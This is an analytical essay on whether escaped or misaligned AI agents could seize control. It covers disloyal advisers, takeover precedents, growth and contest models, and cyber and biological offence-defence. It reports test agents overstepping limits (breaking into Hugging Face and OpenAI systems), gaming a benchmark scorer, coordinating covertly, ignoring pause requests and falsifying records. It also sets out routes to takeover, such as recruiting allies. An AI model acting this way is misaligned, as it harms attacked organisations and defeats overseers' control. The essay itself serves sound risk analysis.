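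Judging an AI adviser by its record takes too long when the result of each decision isn't known for years. Suppose a board makes four major decisions a year and can't judge any of them for five years. After ten years, it has 20 results. It would need about 190 to distinguish an adviser that is right 60% of the time from a coin toss with ordinary statistical confidence, and collecting them would take more than 50 years. A new version of the adviser would presumably replace it long before then.

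Many long plans consist of shorter steps that people can check. Barak expects a self-driving car to drive from New York to Los Angeles by making many short trips, not by learning from a single reward at the end. Similarly, someone who wants to make a billion dollars legally by the end of next year could ask an AI system for a plan, approve its next step, and then ask again as circumstances change. The system could have strategic skill that the user lacks while aiming only for the user's approval of the current step. If this works, people can use AI strategy without relying on an agent that has long-term goals, provided the system can't seize control of the approval process.

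Even if humans approve each step, the adviser still chooses which plan to recommend. If 100 plans would pass every check, a disloyal adviser can recommend the one that best suits its own purposes. For example, several suppliers might meet a company's requirements on price and quality, and the adviser could recommend the one that would leave the company dependent on a hostile firm in five years. Better checks would leave the adviser fewer plans to choose from, and a second adviser with different training might notice problems the checks had missed.

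### Telling the tools what to do

Even a loyal AI tool needs an accurate description of its task. Vanessa Kosoy gave the example of people using short-horizon AI to fight a cyberwar against a long-horizon system. Every important step might be a short task, but people would still have to define what counts as hacking or preventing a hack.

Barak replied that hacking is fairly easy to define, since security researchers already catalogue and score vulnerabilities, and anyone can test whether an attack program works. Kosoy accepted that hacking was an especially bad example for her argument, but said that fully describing how realistic software should behave would take a colossal effort. She added that a mathematical proof that the software was safe would be worthless against an attack on the hardware if the proof assumed that the hardware worked perfectly. She thought the problem was even harder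 outside software, and asked how anyone could verify that their defences against biological attack were foolproof.

Barak's reply is more convincing for finding individual weaknesses than for deciding that a system has none left, because a tool can show its user a vulnerability and a fix but can't show that nothing else is wrong. The agent would also have to tell its own tools what to do, although another commenter suggested that it might have less trouble with this than humans do. Users of ChatGPT often find that it doesn't do quite what they want, whereas an agent with the same abilities built in might be able to use them directly.

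### Agents need trust too

Distrust also limits what an agent can do. Grace's argument that employers will avoid AI systems they can't verify applies more strongly to the jobs that would help an agent take control, since those involve the most money and authority. Barak thinks people would accept an AI as the leader of a company or country only if it were better than a human by a huge margin, because most would initially suspect that it wasn't on their side. Kosoy answered that it might well be that much better. Barak's point is more convincing for an early strategic agent, which plans only somewhat better than capable humans.

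An agent that relied on other AI systems would face a version of Christiano's problem, because those systems might fake their results, misunderstand their tasks or pursue different goals. Copies of the agent would probably share its goals, and Kosoy suggests that AI systems may be able to verify one another's trustworthiness in ways that people can't. But people's defences would probably include systems from other developers, and an agent that wanted those systems' help would have to approach them without knowing how they would respond. If it approached 20 of them, and each independently had a 10% chance of reporting it, it would have about a 12% chance of avoiding exposure.

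## Whether skill at strategy can outweigh greater resources

An AI agent that escaped its developers' control might start with some money and stolen computing power, but people would own nearly everything else, including most of the world's AI systems. To take control, the agent would have to use its resources far better than people used theirs, or acquire many more before anyone stopped it.

### Where human power comes from

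Grace doubts that intelligence by itself brings much power. She writes that human-level intelligence without a society gets you "a piece of rope after millions of lifetimes". She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the oceans. Bob can do this because earlier people passed on knowledge and tools, and because banks and communications let millions of strangers work together.

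Within a society, greater intelligence mostly gets a person a larger share of the same technology. Someone twice as clever as anyone else would still use the same phones and medicines as other people, because one person adds almost nothing to the society's technology. Grace's Manhattan Project example illustrates this for weapons, since an entity somewhat smarter than one person can't do the work of a hundred thousand. But she also thinks the project might have taken twice as much labour without a few individuals, who were more likely to be running it than doing the science. This supports the view that skill at strategy can outweigh resources, because running a project is largely strategic work.

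Power also depends on position. A president has more power than an equally intelligent clerk, and people decide who becomes president. AI systems own no property, can't vote and receive no wages, so the money their work earns goes to their owners. Grace allows that a system writing advertisements might slip in material that served its own goals, but it would gain only a little influence each time.

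She gives part of the reply herself. AI systems can read most of what people have written, and her best guess is that they will easily beat humans at absorbing that knowledge and at coordinating with one another. Some knowledge isn't written anywhere, such as the expertise built into a factory, but an agent could benefit from it by owning or renting the factory, as a human would. A million copies of an agent working together would be more like a society than a single scientist, but an early agent on a few stolen computers couldn't run that many.

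Grace also objects that the standard argument for AI risk would apply equally to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from the public's, seek power and can do far more than any individual, yet people keep them more or less under control. Nate Soares answered that humans "can't stack into superintelligent corps". On this view, hiring more people gives a company more labour but doesn't make it more intelligent. Soares added that if humans could combine in this way, people would have to make sure those corporations had good values.

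One of Grace's own footnotes supports Soares. Suppose several people can solve mathematics problems of difficulty 9, but nobody can solve one of difficulty 10. Society as a whole can't either, so the first AI system that can would overtake everyone at once. Devising a strategy is probably more like solving that problem than like building a bomb, because many mediocre plans can't be combined into a brilliant one. But Soares's reply is about organisations made up only of people. A company with a first-rate AI adviser would have access to a better mind than any of its employees', provided the adviser was loyal.

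### A model of unequal contests

A simple formula from the economics of conflict shows how skill and resources might trade off. Let A be the agent's resources and H the resources that people bring to the contest. Let a be the agent's skill multiplier, meaning how much more it achieves with each unit of resources than people with AI tools do. The agent's chance of winning is then

chance = (aA)^m / ((aA)^m + H^m).

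The exponent m measures how decisive an advantage in strength is. When m is 1, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength. As m rises, the stronger side wins more reliably. The table gives the chance that an agent with a hundredth of people's resources wins.

| Skill multiplier | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15% | 2.9% | 0.09% |
| 10 | 24% | 9% | 1% |
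| 100 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 300 | 63% | 75% | 90% |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured a or m for a struggle between people and AI agents. The Swedish data on chief executives suggest that cognitive ability is only one part of leadership, so even a multiplier of 3 may be too high for an early agent.

In this model, an agent with a hundredth of the resources needs a hundredfold advantage in skill to have an even chance, however decisive the contest is. With less skill than that, it is more likely to win when chance plays a larger part, so it should prefer contests with unpredictable results. It could also try repeatedly, and with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt, 24 independent attempts would give it an even chance of succeeding at least once. A single agent probably wouldn't get 24 attempts, since people would respond to the first failure, but 24 separate agents might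 each get one.

H counts only the resources people actually use. If they noticed the danger late and committed a hundredth of their resources, the two sides would start with equal resources, and an agent with a multiplier of 3 would win 75% of the time when m is 1 and 90% when m is 2. H would also fall if people's AI tools proved unreliable. The formula also assumes that every contest rewards resources in the same way, which would not be true of attacks that need very few resources.

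### Chess with missing pieces

Chess provides measurements of how far skill can make up for a shortage of resources. The project behind Leela Chess Zero, a free neural-network program, has trained versions of it to play people while starting the game without one of its pieces. These versions had played more than a million games by 6 December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025).

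Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports three matches between Leela and Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess. Leela Chess Zero's *leela odds challenges on lichess queen for knight double knight odds* (2026) covers games in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent without a knight. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler collected a month of results from games in which Leela started without its queenside knight, against players with an average rating of 2389. Each player has a minute or two for the whole game in bullet chess, a few minutes in blitz, and somewhat longer in rapid.

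| Leela plays without | Opponents | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |
| Queen, against an opponent without a knight | Mostly international masters | Blitz | Over 86% of the points from 300 games |
| Knight | Online players | Bullet | 472.5 points from 511 games |
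| Knight | Online players | Blitz | 505 points from 551 games |
| Knight | Online players | Rapid | 57 points from 61 games |

Ordinary playing strength doesn't account for these results. Komodo Dragon, another program far stronger than any human, played three matches against grandmasters in which it started each game without one of its knights. It won only 3 of the 21 games, drawing 8 and losing 10. *fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes this as the previous best in official matches at that time limit. Leela's developers trained it specifically for play with a handicap. Sadler explains that a side with fewer pieces gains much less from finding the best moves than from keeping the position tense, and often has to worsen its position to create winning chances. A strategist with few resources might likewise do best by giving its opponents many chances to make mistakes.

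People play chess better when they have longer to think. Standard estimates put the gap between slow chess and blitz at around 500 rating points, and the Leela Chess Zero project found that playing with a handicap seems to widen it. Even so, the project concluded after the Jerusalem match that a master with an extra rook can no longer count on beating the engine in a slow game. Preparation also helps. *Beating Leela Knight Odds With A Gambit By Paul Morphy* describes a win with a very old opening line, which worked because the version of Leela that plays without a knight doesn't avoid well-known openings.

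*The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) also estimates that each point of material is worth roughly 70 rating points, counting a knight as 3 points and a queen as 9. If Leela gives up its queen instead of a knight, a player rated about 420 points lower should therefore do equally well against it.

But Leela without its queen still has 77% of its opponent's material, since a full set of pieces is worth about 39 points and a queen is worth nine, counting each pawn as one. An agent with 1% of people's resources would be like a player with only a king and less than half a pawn, who could not beat any competent opponent.

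Leela's human opponents also had no AI tools. Its style relies on opponents making mistakes that a strong program would rarely make, so a grandmaster who had an extra knight and could copy moves from an equally good program would almost never lose. The results show how large the skill multiplier can be against unaided people, but it could shrink to nearly nothing once they have the same program.

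### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In chess, neither side can recruit the other's pieces, but Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso could gain allies during their conquests. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo uses these three cases to argue that a small force can take over a large region without an overwhelming advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in April 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, intending to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. He took the emperor hostage in his own palace and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. After a revolt drove him out of the capital, he organised a general uprising against the Aztecs and returned to take the city in 1521. Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, promised peace, and captured the emperor at their first meeting. By 1513, Afonso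 de Albuquerque had carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

Kokotajlo thinks the invaders succeeded because they had somewhat better technology, and better strategy and diplomacy learned from earlier conquests. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico. An AI system with advantages of a similar size might therefore succeed without a miraculous weapon.

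Matthew Barnett objected that disease, not strategy, was the main reason Europeans conquered the Americas. He cited estimates that Old World diseases killed 90–95% of the native population, and noted that Europeans didn't conquer most African societies, whose people had immunity, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo answered that plague played no part in Afonso's success, and that even after a 90% loss the Aztecs and Incas would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. Barnett thought that a civilisation stops functioning when it loses nine-tenths of its people, because its chain of command collapses.

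According to Kokotajlo, the death toll at the time of the conquests was closer to half, and smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had killed their emperor and allied with the Tlaxcalans, a neighbouring people. Kokotajlo first limited his conclusion to times of "chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three histories of the conquests. But the Incas were already fighting a civil war that followed an epidemic, so his own account partly supports the narrower conclusion.

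Kokotajlo suggests that the invaders beat societies about 10,000 times their size, or 1,000 times if disease had killed 90% of the people. The contest formula implies that the Spaniards needed an absurd skill multiplier of at least 1,000 for an even chance. The formula fails here because the Spaniards gained local allies, which made the two sides far less unequal. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 defenders. His own men were at most about 1% of his army. With the numbers that close, a modest advantage could decide the battle.

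In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings allies for the next battle, so the conqueror never has to fight everyone at once. A commenter added that Mexico contained many hostile peoples who wanted help against the strongest local power, so the Tlaxcalans were using Cortés as well as serving him. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

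An AI agent could recruit people in the same way, by helping one government or company against its rivals. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict between people with AI advisers and people without them, in which the advisers somehow end up as rulers. Until near the end, the winning side would look like people using AI tools successfully. To prevent the agent from taking power, the other side would have to persuade its allies that they would be its next victims, and nobody managed to do that in time in Mexico.

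Of the three campaigns, Afonso's is the closest to a contest in which both sides have good tools, since some of his enemies had more cannons and gunpowder than he did. But it also had the most limited result. He won ports, while the empires behind them survived, and he had more support from home than the other two commanders. All three campaigns are also famous because they succeeded. When asked about failures, Kokotajlo recalled perhaps six to twelve expeditions that wandered around the Americas and starved, and said that this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

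### How a small share could grow

An agent might close the gap in resources by growing faster than everyone else. Suppose that its resources double every dA years and people's double every dH years. It catches up after

t = log2(H/A) / (1/dA − 1/dH) years.

| Agent's resources at the start, as a share of people's | Agent's doubling time | People's doubling time | Time until they are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
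| 1% | 3 months | 12 months | 2.2 years |
| 0.01% | 3 months | 12 months | 4.4 years |
| 1% | 6 months | 12 months | 6.6 years |
| 1% | 11 months | 12 months | 73 years |
| 1% | 12 months | 12 months | Never |

Starting with a hundred times fewer resources only doubles the agent's waiting time, while slowing its growth to close to people's rate delays it for decades. The agent's small starting resources therefore offer little protection if it can keep growing much faster than everyone else.

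Growth that fast would be hard to sustain and even harder to hide. In the first row, the agent multiplies its resources about 460-fold in 2.2 years. Small investors can sometimes grow that fast by finding opportunities too small for large investors, but they run out of these as they get richer. An agent earning money through stolen accounts or hired humans would also attract more attention as its income rose. Conquest also has limits. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires rarely held more than about 60 million people. The Mongols reached roughly 110 million, but their empire split within a generation.

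Grace separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that whoever has more control now will tend to gain a still larger share. The second is that whoever is more intelligent will gain a larger share even when the opponent starts with more of everything else. The first claim favours people, who begin with nearly all the resources. Only the second favours the agent, and Grace knows of no reason to believe it. The arithmetic is not a reason, because the arithmetic assumes the difference in growth that the claim would have to explain.

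### Whether people could copy the agent

Under Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that difference would disappear. The full assumption is that if people had resources similar to an unaligned AI's and copied its strategy, they would gain a similar amount of "flexible" influence over the long-run future. Flexible influence, such as money or computing power, is useful for many goals.

Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and have every group copy the AI's strategy. On average, the groups would together keep 99% of the resources. In terms of the table, both sides would have the same doubling time, so the AI would never catch up. In practice, the groups could do better by cooperating to shut the AI down.

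The idea takes its name from a proof about certain two-player games in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy too, and both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works because both players have the same moves available, but people and AI agents don't, so the idea has several exceptions.

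The most important exception is unsolved alignment. If people can't build AI systems that serve them, they have no safe way to match an unaligned AI's superhuman planning. Even if alignment is solved, many people might not bother to use the solution, and Christiano worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

People also care about the present, so they may reinvest less than an AI agent would. Suppose both sides could double their resources every 3 months by reinvesting everything they earned, but people reinvested only a quarter and spent the rest. People's resources would then double every 12 months, and an agent that started with 1% as much and reinvested everything would catch up in 2.2 years, even if it were no more skilled. Christiano thinks this impatience gives unaligned AI only a one-time advantage, because the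 people who do care about the distant future can save as much as the AI does. But those people might begin with only a small part of humanity's resources.

In open conflict, an agent could also threaten things that people need and it doesn't, such as food and clean air. People could threaten the agent's electricity and computers in return, but they would usually depend on the same power stations themselves.

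A reader of Christiano's proposal asked how people could copy a strategy too complex for them to understand if their AI systems acted only on their immediate wishes. Christiano replied that people could ask for influence in general terms. For example, an owner might tell an AI system to make money and keep the owner in control of the company and its profits, without choosing how. This would let people benefit from plans they couldn't understand, but an AI system following those instructions is itself a strategic agent. The strategy-stealing assumption therefore supports the view that people with loyal AI agents could compete with other strategic agents, which is close to Barak's later position. It offers little support for the view that human strategists could do so using AI tools for bounded tasks.

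### A lead built up gradually

A decisive strategic advantage might also arise without a sudden jump in ability. *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (Sotala, 2016) distinguishes such an advantage from a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system becomes superhuman and uncontrollable within a relatively short time. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues from history that the advantage does not require a hard takeoff.

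Kokotajlo was answering people who expect AI to develop more like the Industrial Revolution. They think many projects will advance together, trading and stealing technology, so that the leader's rivals are never far behind. In his account, they also expect coalitions to form against any leader that becomes threatening. Kokotajlo replied that modest leads matter more when progress is fast. By a "soft takeoff" he means roughly the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He imagines the Germany of 1939 sent back to 1910, with 29 years of extra military technology. In a soft takeoff, a project would have an equivalent lead if it were between three and a half months and three years ahead of its rivals.

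One reader objected that the transported Germany would soon have been unable to fight, because the world of 1910 lacked the trade and supply networks its factories and army relied on. This applies Grace's point about society to a whole country. An AI project far ahead of everyone else might similarly need chips that no supplier could yet make. But software needs fewer new suppliers than tanks do, so the objection probably matters less for an advantage in hacking or persuasion.

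The argument also depends on how fast discoveries leak. If rivals copy each discovery two years late and progress is ten times as fast as in the industrial era, the leader is ahead by the equivalent of 20 years of industrial-era progress. If AI also makes copying ten times as fast, the delay shrinks to about ten weeks and the lead to the equivalent of two years. A leader could slow the leaks by keeping its discoveries secret, but it would give up whatever it might have earned by selling them. A few months after publishing the post, Kokotajlo realised that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed". *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* explains the flaw and presents an improved version of the argument.

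Any lead of this kind would at first belong to the company or country whose staff were using the AI. A misaligned agent would benefit only if it gained control of the leading project. It would then no longer be starting with only 1% of its opponents' resources, because it could have the best AI research in the world and perhaps a government's protection. Keeping control of the leading project may therefore matter more for humans than having more resources than agents that have escaped.

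Even a very large lead might not be decisive against a nuclear power. Experts who spoke to Rodriguez argued that even a first strike that was 95% effective would be an enormous gamble. If the opponent had 1,000 warheads, 50 would survive. The attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike against the real target, so it could hardly ever be confident of success. A misaligned agent might care less than a government about losing cities, but it would still need its data centres and the power stations that supply them.

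## Attack and defence between AI agents and humans with AI tools

Two sides with the same AI tools can still differ greatly in how secure they are, because attackers and defenders use the tools for different jobs. An attacker needs only one way into a company's network, while the company has to close every way in that an attacker might find.

The offence-defence balance is the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks", a definition quoted in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). According to *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), the term can also refer to how much damage attacks do or how far they let one side coerce the other. These meanings can conflict. If AI made break-ins easier and ten times as common, but let companies recover within minutes, each attack would achieve less. In a struggle for control, the most important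 question is whether an attack does something that people can't reverse.

### When both sides get better tools

In 2019, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between attack and defence changes as both sides invest more. As *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) summarises their work on cybersecurity, extra investment tends to help attackers when overall investment is low and defenders when it is high.

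A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that a program has ten serious flaws, and that each side searches separately, with a probability p of finding any given flaw. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one that the defender missed, so

chance of a break-in = 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))^10.

The last column of the table shows what happens if the defender repairs only nine in ten of the flaws it finds.

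| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Break-in, if the defender repairs all it finds | Break-in, if it repairs nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 96% |
| 90% | 61% | 85% |
| 99% | 9% | 68% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 65% |

The two sides have equal tools in every row, but the attacker's chance of success ranges from 1% to 96%. Better tools help the attacker until each side finds about half the flaws, and then they help the defender. But if the defender leaves a tenth of the known flaws unrepaired, even the best tools can't bring the attacker's chance below about 65%.

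The advantage also depends on who uses a tool first. Two copies of the same AI tool will tend to find the same flaws, so a developer who runs the tool before releasing a program can remove most of what an attacker with that tool would find. If the attacker gets a new tool a month before the developer does, the attacker has the advantage.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that they found large differences between kinds of military conflict, and that missiles probably favour the attacker. It adds that even a very capable AI model for predicting proteins might not easily find cures for toxic agents that a weaker model helped develop.

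### Defenders who can't or won't use their tools

In his exchange with Kosoy, Barak described computer security as a cat-and-mouse game in which both sides look for unknown flaws, one to exploit them and the other to fix them. He thought this would continue with powerful AI, which would help both sides without necessarily favouring either.

Barak and Edelman distinguish three ways of dealing with bad actors: prevention, deterrence and alignment. They write that AI safety research has concentrated on alignment because researchers expect AI systems to be too powerful for the other two. They think prevention could work better than those researchers expect. For example, people with short-horizon AI might greatly expand the use of formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification. This would also protect people against human criminals, so it would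 be worth doing even if no AI agent ever attacked. Kosoy's objection that a proof is only as good as its assumptions about the hardware would still apply.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that defenders may be unable or unwilling to use the capabilities they have. This could happen even if their AI systems are loyal and as capable as the attacker's. For example, a bank's AI might trace an attack to computers in another country and be able to disable them within a minute. But the bank may have no legal right to do so, and its directors may not want an AI system to act abroad on its own judgment. An attacking agent that ignores the law has neither problem. Laws can change in an emergency, but usually not within hours.

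Byrnes's point also applies to ordinary neglect. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes that Garfinkel and Dafoe's result is relevant only if companies invest in their defences. A hospital that can't take its old software offline gains little from a tool that lists that software's flaws.

AI has made software flaws easier to find for both attackers and defenders. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tools for detecting these flaws may also help criminals to exploit them. *The AIpocalypse or how LLM-based exploitation is the new normal*, a blog post from April 2026, argues that AI agents currently favour attackers because they have automated several kinds of work that once needed a lot of manual analysis. Developers can automate the search for flaws in their own software, but they also have to write, test and distribute fixes. Barak's claim is therefore more convincing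 about finding flaws than about fixing them in time.

### Trying again after a failure

In the model of unequal contests above, an agent with a 2.9% chance of success per attempt had a 51% chance of succeeding at least once in 24 independent attempts (1 − 0.971^24). But real attempts are not independent, because a failure can alert the defenders and teach the attacker something.

| Effect of each failure on the next attempt | Chance of at least one success in 24 attempts |
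|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Cuts its chance of success by a fifth | 14% |
| Raises its chance of success by a tenth | 94% |

If each failure cuts the next attempt's chance by a fifth, the attacker's total chance of success would reach only about 14%, even with unlimited further attempts. An attacker in this position should prepare one good attempt. If it is mostly the attacker who learns from failures, it should start early and try often. Defenders can make the contest more like the second row of the table by noticing failed attempts, finding out what caused them and changing something before the next one.

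The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested AI agents in conditions like those of the first row. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed the institute's simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a newer version later completed it in 6 of 10. The network had no active defenders. If nobody responds to failed attempts, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time would get through at least once in three attempts 66% of the time, and one that succeeds 60% of the time would do so 94% of the time. Success rates could be much lower against a company whose staff were watching. Ten attempts per version are too few to be strong evidence of improvement, since equally capable systems would differ by at least this much about 37% of the time.

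### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents faced real human defenders in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability with 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of those tasks, and some of the 198 may be impossible. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had given them fewer safeguards than its products have. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat.

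The defenders had several warnings. OpenAI's technical report says that in late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out a shared internal service. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed testing on 7 July, but by the next day agents had found another flaw and were back on the internet. The people leading the response to the outage hadn't realised how much the agents were cooperating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

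METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then found a new message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Deterrence would probably work badly against agents that accept such risks. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90% of the 533 already established on the board when the attack began.

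On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet. The agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers the next day, a Saturday. According to OpenAI, they went from initial access in one part of the company's systems to administrator-level access in several in under 13 hours. They ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

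*A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* (skybrian) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recoverable actions by the agents. Fortune (2026) reports that most of these achieved nothing, but together they opened a path. This looks more like the last row of the table than the second, because the agents shared what they learned before the defenders responded. One agent's useful discovery was available to hundreds of others within hours.

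AI tools also played a large part in the defence, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A language model that sorts security alerts helped reveal the intrusion. Staff then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, work out which credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoys. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alert system so that serious alerts reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

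Hugging Face first tried commercial AI models for the analysis. These ran on their developers' servers, and their safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The company had been temporarily unable to use capable tools, much as Byrnes fears. But it solved the problem quickly, and other organisations could prepare by having a downloadable model ready.

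Hugging Face's defence was only part of the reason the attack ended. Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs stopped at the same time, and METR's investigators could not find out why. By that morning, all the central coordinators the investigators had identified were gone, and the remaining agents had learned little of use about the test. Activity fell sharply before Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. If the coordinators had kept running, the attack would have been harder to stop.

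OpenAI took longer to notice. From 13 to 19 July, agents attacked OpenAI's networks and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led staff to investigate, and the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the main family of models, but they then found another version and shut that down on 29 July. Although OpenAI controlled the computers on which the agents ran, it took nine days to complete the shutdown after linking the incident to Hugging Face's.

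OpenAI also had AI monitors reading its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but it hadn't applied them to these tests. By the company's own estimate, made afterwards, the monitors it runs now would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. An alert helps only if someone acts on it, though, as the one on 27 June showed. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false.

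Some agents refused to take part. One described the break-in as "clearly unethical", and others tried to stop the transfer of private data. Another hesitated because its instructions didn't cover real companies, but continued when a second agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. Agents also obstructed one another's work and ignored requests to pause. A large group of agents may therefore be harder to coordinate than you'd expect from copies of a single mind. But the refusals didn't protect Hugging Face, and OpenAI learned of the attack from its security alerts.

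The agents showed much more skill at hacking than at strategy. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't. Many already had an answer that would have passed, so days of work by hundreds of agents gained them nothing. An early strategic agent would presumably choose its targets better. It would also have more reason to hide, whereas these agents conspicuously knocked out a service a week before the attack.

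METR's account is limited because the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable, and their data left out a small part of the activity. Agents had inserted false entries into about 7% of the agent records the investigators examined, although all those they noticed were small. An attacker that could falsify more of its records would make it harder for people to learn from its failures. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it might be the last.

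Some defences don't depend on speed. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the maintainer of an open-source project had refused malicious code. A maintainer decides which changes enter the project, so anyone trying to add malicious code that way has to get past a person who can take as long as they like to review it. The software company described earlier gave up this protection for the third or so of its code changes that it let through without human review.

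### Biological attacks

Biology may favour attackers more than software does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that biology already favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to patients. AI can shorten the design stage without speeding up those later steps much.

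Suppose infections double every week, and a vaccine takes 30 days to design and another 100 to test, make and distribute. Using AI to cut the design stage to one day would prevent about an 18-fold increase in infections, but they could still grow about 20,000-fold during the remaining 100 days if nothing slowed them. People would therefore depend on measures that need no new medicine, such as isolating patients and cleaning indoor air, and on governments that could organise them. An attacker must also do physical work, which gives people a chance to stop the attack before an outbreak begins. Once an outbreak has begun, however, having the same AI tools as the attacker would do little to make up for a shortage of factories or a public that ignored the health authorities.

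### From a successful attack to a decisive advantage

The agents that broke into Hugging Face succeeded in their attack but came nowhere near gaining a decisive strategic advantage. They lost their access within about two days of running their first commands there. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. The agents had no income or computers of their own, and they stopped working when OpenAI ended their runs.

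An agent that wanted lasting control would have to keep its access after people discovered it, or use that access beforehand to gain something they couldn't take back. OpenAI's agents briefly had administrator access to part of a leading AI developer's systems, but there is no sign that they tried to use it to run more copies of themselves or to influence the next models.

An attacker has the advantage of needing only one way in, but it loses that advantage when it has to defeat every defender. Suppose ten organisations could each stop an agent from taking control, and the agent has a 90% chance of disabling any one of them. If the attempts are independent, it has only about a 35% chance of disabling all ten. Its chances would be much better if the ten relied on the same software or AI model.

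People might also fail to act together. Hugging Face didn't know at first which model had attacked it or who was running the model, and Schneier says the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. An agent that made its attacks look like a rival government's could turn some of its opponents against each other.

To prevent AI agents from gaining a decisive advantage, people would need to keep enough capacity to fight back. But they might have to stop every attempt to cause a catastrophe that leaves nobody in control, such as the release of a deadly pathogen.
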